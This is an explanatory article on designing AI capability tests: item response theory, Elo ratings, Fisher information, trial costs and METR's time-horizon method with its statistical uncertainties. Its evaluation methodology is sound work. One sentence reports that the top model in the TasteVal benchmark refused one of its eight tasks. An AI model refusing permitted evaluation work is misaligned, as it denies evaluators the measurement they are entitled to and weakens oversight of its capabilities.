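# Choosing opponents and task difficulty to get the most information from AI capability tests

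## Ability, difficulty and the price of a trial

A capability test is a set of tasks or contests that evaluators use to estimate what an AI system can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests to compare systems, track progress and find out whether a system is close to a capability level at which its developer has promised further safeguards. A trial is one attempt by a system at a task, or one game against an opponent, with a recorded result that is usually a pass or a fail.

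When tests consisted of short questions, a single trial cost very little and evaluators could run thousands. Tests of agents, meaning AI systems that work on their own for hours with a computer, cost much more. An evaluator may be able to afford only a few dozen long runs, or a handful of paid experts for comparison, and must still say how capable the system is and how far to trust the answer. Some of those trials will add little information, because the evaluator learns almost nothing when a system passes a task it was almost certain to pass or fails one it had almost no chance of passing. Deciding which tasks to set, which opponents and human experts to bring in, and how long to let a match run is a problem of experimental design. Most of the methods for solving it come from school examinations and chess.

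### One scale for systems and tasks

The basic move is to place systems and tasks on the same line. A system's position is its ability, θ (theta), the number that a statistical model assigns to a test-taker to predict its chance of success. A task's position is its difficulty, b, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of succeeding. Item response theory is the family of models that estimate both sets of numbers together from a table of passes and fails. ("Item" is the examiners' word for a question or task.)

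The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when the gap is zero. A system one unit above the task succeeds 73% of the time, and a system three units above it 95% of the time. The curve is symmetrical, so a system three units below the task succeeds 5% of the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7.

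The zero point is arbitrary, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter on fitting these models to AI results, therefore recommends fixing the scale by a convention, such as setting the average ability to zero. Differences between abilities are still meaningful but ratios are not, so a system with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

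Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a number for this, the discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 this is the Rasch curve again. A system one unit above a task succeeds 88% of the time if the task's discrimination is 2, but only 62% if it is 0.5. When a task has high discrimination, systems below a certain level seldom pass it and systems above that level seldom fail. A task with an unreliable environment would probably have low discrimination, because luck decides many of the runs. A further version of the model adds a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions, because even a system that guesses at random gets about one in four right when there are four options. This parameter is usually unnecessary for long agent tasks.

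"Chance of success" is a more concrete idea for an AI system than for a schoolchild. A child remembers a question the second time, but an evaluator can give a system with no memory of earlier attempts the same task a hundred times and count the passes. This measures the probability in the formula directly, though evaluators don't run that many attempts when the task is expensive.

### An opponent in place of a task

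Some capabilities show themselves best in contests, such as games, debates, or attack and defence in computer security. The standard model here is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that player i beats player j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the Rasch curve with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. *Models*, a companion chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the two as mathematically the same model, differing only in what the second number represents.

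Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same curve in different units. A player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

where R is a rating and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so one unit on the Rasch scale is worth about 174 Elo points. A player who is 200 points ahead should score 76%. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets the size of the step. With K = 20, the favourite in that game gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

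If a task's discrimination is 1, a coding agent facing a task one unit above its ability will succeed about 27% of the time, the same rate as a chess program facing an opponent 174 points above it. The result also carries the same amount of information about each. What holds for the best task difficulty therefore also holds for the best opponent strength. In practice, though, an opponent can improve, tire or change its style, while a task's difficulty stays the same unless someone leaks the solution.

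Researchers arrived at this curve several times. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace its use in educational testing back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1925 he placed each test question at the point on the ability scale where half the test-takers would answer it correctly, and he noticed that the questions' curves were S-shaped, with varying slopes. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, published the one- and two-parameter models in 1952, using the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. In the late 1950s Allan Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic curve given above, which is easier to work with. Rasch worked separately in Denmark. His 1960 book gives the chance of success as the person's proficiency divided by the sum of proficiency and difficulty, and the Rasch curve follows when both are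 put on a logarithmic scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used that fraction in 1929 to rank chess players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 for paired comparisons, and Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong chess player, built the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. In the 2010s the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues began to fit the models from educational testing to machine-learning systems.

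### How sure a result is

Suppose a system passes 15 of 30 trials, a pass rate of 50%. Another 30 trials of the same kind might well have produced 13 passes, or 18. The standard error is how far the estimated pass rate would typically be from the true value if the evaluator could repeat the whole test many times. For a pass rate p from n independent trials, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is about 9 percentage points.

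A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, so even after 30 expensive trials, the interval for the system's pass rate still runs from 32% to 68%. About 95 in every 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value. More trials narrow the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it would take 120 trials.

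If all 30 tasks have the same difficulty, the best estimate of the system's ability is that difficulty, plus or minus about 0.7 units.

Such intervals can be wide in practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them. It compared models with human experts by computing time, so a model that reaches the experts' score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It may be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient, a difference that matters to anyone forecasting how fast AI will speed up its own development. The model made six runs per task, but there were only eight tasks and it refused one of them. Results often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so most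 of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs on the same tasks would have narrowed the interval very little.

Confidence intervals also don't cover doubt about whether a score generalizes beyond the kind of questions asked. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that passed 430 of 500 questions. The standard formula produces an interval from 83% to 89%, which is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more questions of the same sort. People usually read such a score as "strong reasoning ability", which is a much broader claim.

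### Why pass rates do not carry over from one test to another

A raw pass rate depends on both the system's ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose system A has an ability of 1 and takes a test whose tasks all have difficulty 0. It passes 73% of them. System B has an ability of 2, but its tasks all have difficulty 3, so it passes only 27%. Comparing the pass rates would wrongly rank A above B, and running more trials would only increase confidence in that ranking.

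If the difficulties are known, correcting for them is simple. System A's odds of success are 2.7 to 1, which puts it one unit above its tasks, at an ability of 1. System B's odds are 1 to 2.7, which puts it one unit below its tasks, at an ability of 2. But estimating the difficulties on a common scale requires systems that have attempted tasks from both tests, or some other link between the tests.

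When every system takes the same test, the Rasch model ranks the systems in the same order as their number of passes. Under this model, the number of passes contains all the test's information about a system's ability, so it doesn't matter which tasks the system passed. It does matter in the two-parameter model, where a pass on a task with high discrimination counts for more. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues found that estimated ability and average score put language models in the same order on a set of questions about online comments.

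Their larger result is better evidence that the scale is useful. They fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then used it to predict answers they had held back. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the fitted model assigned the higher chance of success to the right one about 83% of the time. That is rather good for a method that allows only one number per language model and one per question. However, the result comes from large banks of questions, and long agent tasks may not fit the model as well.

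### What a trial costs

Even when each run is inexpensive, repeating runs can make a test expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. That covered only one run of each combination of model and task. Eight runs of each would have cost around $320,000.

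Long tasks and the strongest models are where the money goes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models 77 tasks, each with a limit of three hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, cost about $397 per task and $30,581 for the full set, while the cheapest, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, cost $3.71 per task. (These are estimates from list prices with no discount for repeated text, so the real bills may have been lower.)

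GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on tasks it did not solve and $101 on tasks it solved. Failures cost more because a stuck agent keeps going until time runs out, and the model has to read a longer history at every step. Tasks far beyond a system's ability are therefore a poor use of money, since the evaluator pays the most for a result that was already certain.

Stopping runs early saves computing, but it changes what the test measures. With a limit of one hour, Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly concludes that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability of agents, and even how fast the frontier seems to move.

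Testing people costs more than testing models. In TasteVal, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests biology skills that matter for biosecurity, paid trained biologists less, at $200 for each finished task with a limit of five hours. But its three tasks still took 175 hours of expert work and produced only 9 to 13 usable results each.

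Each trial also has to be graded. For PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading at $66 per paper with a small AI model as judge and about $830 with a larger one. Building the tasks takes labour too. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of theirs took an average of 30 hours to design and implement. An evaluator does this work once for all the systems that take the test, whereas every trial requires more computing and grading.

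Finally, every additional person or company that sees a task adds to the risk of a leak. If the solution gets into a model's training data, the task is no longer useful for testing that model, because a pass may show only that the model memorized the solution. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret for this reason, but this means outsiders cannot inspect them.

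## Why an even contest tells the most

Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how much a trial should narrow the estimate of a system's ability. For a task with discrimination a and chance of success P, it is

I = a² × P(1 − P)

The information from independent trials adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

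### Where the formula comes from

An evaluator can estimate a system's ability by running it many times on one task and working backwards from the pass rate. The pass rate will be off by some amount because of luck. A single pass or fail has a variance of P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. This quantity also appears in the standard error of the pass rate, and it is largest when P is 50%.

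The effect of an error in the pass rate on the ability estimate depends on the slope of the curve, meaning how fast P changes with ability. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals a(θ − b), so it rises by a for each unit of ability. A small change in P changes this logarithm by that amount divided by P(1 − P), so the slope of the curve is aP(1 − P). An error of one percentage point in the pass rate causes only a small error in the ability estimate where the curve is steep, but a large one where it is nearly flat.

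The standard error of the ability is the standard error of the pass rate divided by the slope. Information is 1 over the square of that error, so for one trial

I = slope² / variance = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The formula "slope squared over variance" holds for any curve. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) starts from it for tests with and without guessing.

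An even trial gives the most information even though its result is the noisiest. A system passes a task at its own level half the time and a task three units easier 95% of the time (both with a = 1). The typical scatter of a result is 2.4 times smaller on the easier task, but the curve there is 5.5 times flatter, which more than cancels the benefit of less noise. The easier task provides only 18% as much information, so it would take 166 trials on it to match 30 trials on the even one.

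An evaluator who slightly misjudges a task's difficulty loses very little information, however, because the amount falls slowly as the pass rate moves away from 50%. A task that the system passes 30% or 70% of the time still gives 84% of the maximum, and the information falls to half only at about 15% and 85%.

No task is the most informative for every system. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a language model whose ability rose steadily during training, and calculated how informative each question was in HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start of training and very difficult ones at the end.

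The rule also works reasonably well on real agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used published results from eight agent benchmarks to test how well a subset of tasks could recover the full ranking of the agents. Tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70% gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The same number of random tasks gave 0.82, and the hardest tasks gave only 0.64. The easiest tasks gave 0.89, but mostly because they overlapped with the middle ones. When a benchmark has few easy tasks, its easiest half includes many of medium difficulty. These pass rates are averages over a mixed group of agents, so a 50% task was not an even match for the strongest or the weakest of them. Even this crude version of the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on seven of the benchmarks. The eighth, SciCode,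 had only about four tasks in the middle band, too few for the method to work.

### The cost of a mismatch in Elo points

For Elo ratings, the expected score E takes the place of P, and the constant ln 10/400, about 0.0058, takes the place of a:

I = (ln 10/400)² × E(1 − E)

The table shows how precisely a match measures a new player's rating, assuming there are no draws and the opponent's rating is known exactly.

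| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score | Standard error after 30 games | Games needed for a standard error of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63 points | 48 |
| 200 | 76% | 74 points | 66 |
| 400 | 91% | 110 points | 146 |
| 600 | 97% | 184 points | 406 |
| 800 | 99% | 320 points | 1,231 |

A gap of 200 points adds few games to the number needed, while a gap of 400 triples it. The last row makes short matches look more informative than they are. With a gap of 800 points, the favourite would win all 30 games about three times in four, and a clean sweep shows only that the gap is large, without setting an upper limit on it.

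The same quantity affects how quickly the uncertainty in a player's rating shrinks. In an algorithm from *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023), each game reduces that uncertainty by an amount that depends on (ln 10/400)² × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. If a player's rating has a standard error of 200 points, one game against an equal opponent of known strength would reduce the error to about 173 points, while one game against an opponent 800 points stronger or weaker would reduce it to about 199.

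### Sharp tasks and dull tasks

Discrimination is squared in the formula, so doubling it quadruples the information when the task's difficulty matches the model's ability. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,815 questions from a Chinese examination for medical students. The questions' discriminations ran from 0.44 to 1.52, so the most discriminating question could give about 12 times as much information as the least discriminating.

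A sharp task can therefore beat a dull one even when the dull one is a perfect match, as these values of I show:

| Gap between ability and difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A task with a discrimination of 2 gives more information than a perfectly matched task with a discrimination of 1, as long as its difficulty is within about 1.3 units of the system's ability. But its information falls off faster as the gap grows, and at three units even the least discriminating task in the table gives more.

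Chang and Ying consider the extreme case, in which discrimination grows without limit. The information from a task then goes to infinity if its difficulty exactly equals the ability, and to zero otherwise. They construct a test in which each task is much more discriminating than the one before and its difficulty equals the latest estimate of ability. With some probability, the estimate gets stuck at a wrong value, however long the test goes on. Real tasks never discriminate that sharply, but the example shows why an evaluator who knows a system's ability only roughly shouldn't choose tasks by discrimination alone.

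Very low discrimination is often a sign that something is wrong with the task. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions in their data had a wrong answer marked as correct.

### Guessing and faulty tasks

In the three-parameter curve, the guessing parameter, c, sets a floor under the chance of success:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is no longer the point of even odds, but the point halfway between the floor and 100%. A pass has become ambiguous, because the system may only have been lucky. The best task is then somewhat easier, and Chang and Ying give its difficulty as

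b = θ − (1/a) × ln[(1 + √(1 + 8c))/2]

With four options and pure guessing, the guessing parameter c is 0.25. If the discrimination parameter a is 1, the most informative question has a difficulty 0.31 units below the system's ability, and the system answers it correctly 68% of the time. This question gives only 62% as much information as the best question without guessing. With two options, the system answers the most informative question correctly 81% of the time, and the information falls to 36% of what the best question gives without guessing.

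Guessing also makes it worse to choose a question that is too hard than one that is equally too easy. With four options, a question two units too easy gives almost three times as much information as one two units too hard, because most correct answers to the hard question are guesses. The true guessing floor may differ from one over the number of options, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that it is often lower in practice, so evaluators should estimate it from data if they can.

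On long agent tasks, a faulty grader has the same effect as guessing. Ndzomga cites an audit of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven of them, either a trivial agent could pass some tasks without the skill being tested or the grader gave credit for wrong solutions.

The opposite fault puts a ceiling on the curve. If a task's software environment crashes in 10% of runs, even a perfect system will pass only 90% of the time. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) models this ceiling with a fourth parameter. The mathematics mirrors the guessing case, so the most informative task is slightly harder than an even match, by 0.16 units in this example, and the ceiling removes about 18% of the information.

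### Draws

A draw scores half a point, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss, so draws reduce the variance of results. Between equal players, the variance of one game is (1 − D)/4, where D is the share of draws. If 60% of games end in draws, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.10. As long as the expected score still follows the Elo curve, the standard error after 30 games then falls from 63 Elo points to 40.

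Partial credit on a task can help in the same way. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend the formula to scores between 0 and 1. They multiply the variance by a noise factor, k, and divide the information by k. When k is below 1, graded scores are less noisy than pass-or-fail scores, so each trial gives more information.

But if draws are common because it is too easy to avoid losing, they also hide differences in strength, as has happened in computer chess. According to a July 2022 forum post quoted by Lazy_Frank in *Testing depend largely on good Openings*, the top five programs on one rating list were within four Elo points of each other because the best programs hardly ever lost from balanced opening positions. Even with 90% draws, which reduce variance, it would take about 3,000 games to reduce the standard error of such a gap to two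 Elo points.

Testers responded by starting games from positions in which one side has an advantage, and having each program play both sides. According to Pohl's *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, this change would cut the draw rate in tests of Stockfish, a leading chess program, from around 90% to around 50%. The side with the advantage is then about as likely to win as to draw, so a small difference in strength can change the result.

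An opening can be too lopsided to show which player is stronger. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, one user played two copies of Stockfish against each other and let one search twice as many positions per move. The user estimated that in about a quarter of the openings, whichever copy had the better side won each game, so the two results cancelled out despite the extra search.

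Draw rates also make Elo gaps a poor guide to how many games a match needs. Stockfish's testers therefore use "normalized Elo", which measures a difference in strength relative to the noise of a single game. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that, with this measure, the expected length of a test depends only on the differences the testers want to tell apart, whatever the draw rate or openings.

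### What the rule assumes

The formula holds only if the curve is right, and in some known cases it isn't. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study of matches between about 200 chess programs, which the Bradley–Terry model did not fit well. Human ratings can also drift. In March 2024, after years of deflation, the international chess federation (FIDE) compressed the ratings between 1000 and 2000, as its *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) describes. Although neither player had changed, a gap of 400 points in that range became 240, and the formula's prediction for the favourite fell from 91% to 80%.

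Choosing tasks with a statistical model that is too simple can be worse than choosing them at random. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used small sets of tasks to predict an agent's pass rate on a full test. The average error was 4.4 percentage points with 50 random tasks and 6.5 with 50 tasks chosen to maximize information under the Rasch model. A richer model, with several abilities and a discrimination parameter for each task, reduced the error to 2.8 points. The Rasch version matched random choice only at around 75 to 100 tasks, which is more than many evaluators of agents can run.

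The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Ten runs on the same task usually give less information than it predicts, because the runs tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator also needs some idea of the system's ability to find an even match, and otherwise must spread the tasks over a range of difficulty.

### Information per dollar

The rule applies only when all trials cost the same. When they don't, the evaluator should divide each task's information by its cost and choose the task with the highest ratio.

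An easier task can give more information per dollar than an even match if it costs less per run. Suppose one task is an even match for a system and costs $300 per run, while another costs $100 and the system passes it 85% of the time. Both have a discrimination of 1. The even task gives 0.25 of information per run, or 0.83 per $1,000. The easier task gives 0.13 per run, or 1.28 per $1,000. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 requires total information of 4, which takes 16 runs of the even task ($4,800) or 32 runs of the easier one ($3,200).

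With agents, the cost also depends on the result: in the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's failures cost about 6.6 times as much as its successes. If that ratio held at every level of difficulty, the best chance of success would be

P = 1 / (1 + √(cost of a success / cost of a failure))

which comes to 72%. Tasks at that level give about 19% more information per dollar than even matches, and almost twice as much as tasks with a 28% chance of success. The true advantage is probably smaller, since the unsolved tasks may have been longer to begin with. Still, when failures are expensive, it makes sense to choose tasks that are a little too easy.

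Systems differ in price even more than tasks do. Ndzomga reports that different agents cost from $0.08 to $32 per task on the same coding benchmark. Testing either of two systems can reduce uncertainty about which is better, so Balkır and colleagues give the next trial to the system expected to reduce it more per dollar. Under their rule, a system that costs a hundredth as much as its rival gets roughly ten times as many trials.

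### When ability is not the question

All of this concerns the precision of one number, the system's ability. An evaluator with a different question may need different tasks.

Someone who wants to predict the pass rate on a full benchmark needs a sample that resembles the benchmark. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* warns that maximizing information alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar to each other, which makes the prediction worse. Its method sorts the tasks into bands of difficulty and picks the most informative ones within each band. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a related result for agents that operate a computer through its screen. With 32 tasks, a sample spread randomly across difficulty levels predicted the full score to within 5.1 percentage points on average, while a one-parameter ability model was off by 8.1. (The model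 had only eight other agents to learn from, so its estimates of difficulty were probably poor.)

A developer looking for weaknesses to fix has a different aim, so *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) judges task-selection methods separately on how well they estimate a success rate and how early they find failures. Tasks that the system usually fails are good for finding failures, though each adds little to the estimate of ability.

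The difference matters most when the question is whether a system can ever do something dangerous. Suppose a system succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts. Each attempt gives only 8% as much information about ability as an even match. But a single success proves that the system can do it, and 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Fifty trials on easier attacks would measure the system's ability much more precisely, but the evaluator would have to rely on the curve to predict its success rate on the hard one. If all 50 attempts at the hard attack failed, the system's success rate would probably be below about 6%, but it might still be capable of the attack.

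## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

To find an even match, an evaluator needs to know roughly how hard a task is before running a system on it. A new task has no record of passes and fails to estimate this from. The best-known substitute is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. Evaluators can measure this time before any AI system can do the task, and most people have some idea of what a two-hour job involves.

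METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, bases its time horizon measure on human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The system usually works several times faster than the people did.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR's main instrument for most of 2026, contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning; five from RE-Bench, which tests research engineering; and 66 small software actions that take a person less than a minute.

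First, people make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which averages their logarithms. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow person has less influence on the result. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Each system gets six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

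Finally, METR fits a curve to each system's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of h as the ability, the logarithm of t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. But β varies by system rather than by task, so all tasks have the same discrimination for a given system. The fit also gives less weight to each task from a large family, so nine tasks from one family count as much as three unrelated ones.

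The task length at which a system succeeds with probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which makes the 80% horizon h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore only about 70 minutes. With these values, the curve gives:

| Human time | Chance of success | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
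| 15 minutes | 91% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 93% |

Because the curve is shallow, an evaluator could choose tasks that take people between 4 and 30 hours and lose at most a tenth of the information.

But the curve is an average over many tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single task of the right length therefore has only about a one in three chance of giving mixed results, so it is safer to pick several tasks of that length than to run one of them repeatedly.

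### Errors in the human times

In a note from March 2026, METR estimated how accurate its human times are. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. If one person takes three hours, the true length could easily be one hour or nine. Under the same assumptions about noise, the mean of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. When METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

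Estimates make up 29% of the task lengths in the whole suite, but most of the lengths for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, Tadepalli counts only five that people completed under timed conditions, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. METR is therefore least sure about the lengths that matter most for testing the strongest systems.

This noise does limited damage to the choice of tasks. Suppose an evaluator picks a task for Opus 4.6 that supposedly takes 12 hours but really takes 3 or 48. The chance of success is then about 70% or 30% instead of 50%, which still gives 84% of the maximum information. (The real loss is somewhat larger, because errors in the lengths have already flattened the curve used for this calculation.)

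Noise in the recorded task lengths affects the horizon itself more. The longest recorded lengths probably include many overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of systems near the top of the suite. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for frontier systems.

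Some errors bias the measured times in a known direction. Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up might have needed the longest. METR's bonuses for speed have a similar effect. The participants' lack of background on each task probably makes tasks look longer, since someone who already knew the code would probably have finished sooner. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the frontier horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

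The human times are good enough for following a trend. They are much less reliable for deciding whether a system has passed a fixed mark such as eight hours, because the answer may depend on how the analyst treats people who failed the task.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and the fitted curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would pass 37% of tasks that long. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough for the curve to predict near-certain failure, which leaves little evidence for setting an upper limit on the system's time horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker explains that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which was 14.5 hours at the time, to about 8 or 20. It is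 also hard to derive a limit from the raw results. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

With so few failures at the top, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them, and each such failure counts heavily against the fit. This flattens the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Besides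 wasting money, tasks far below a system's level can therefore distort the estimate if the curve has the wrong shape at the easy end.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also checked how well each curve predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted them best, which suggests there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

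Removing METR's public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Most of these alternative results still lie inside the original interval, but it is so wide that almost any plausible result would.

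METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but the frontier horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses. At that rate it grows about sevenfold in a year, so a suite that ends at 30 hours would need tasks of around 200 hours a year later to keep the same headroom. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some might fail.

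METR published a successor to its old task suite on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. On the more conventional tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. That is longer than any task in the old suite. But the lengths of the added tasks are also estimates, and with the usual error, a task estimated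 at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

### Where longer does not mean harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's own data from 228 tasks and 26 systems. They gave each task a difficulty of its own:

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula makes it a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The family effect allows all the tasks in a family to be harder or easier than their lengths suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The chance of success then follows the Rasch model, with one slope for all systems. Another parameter accounts for the tendency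 of repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

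To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model to four groups at a time and predicted the results in the fifth. The spline predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the spline's horizon estimate lies outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the two versions give nearly the same results, and for most individual systems the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

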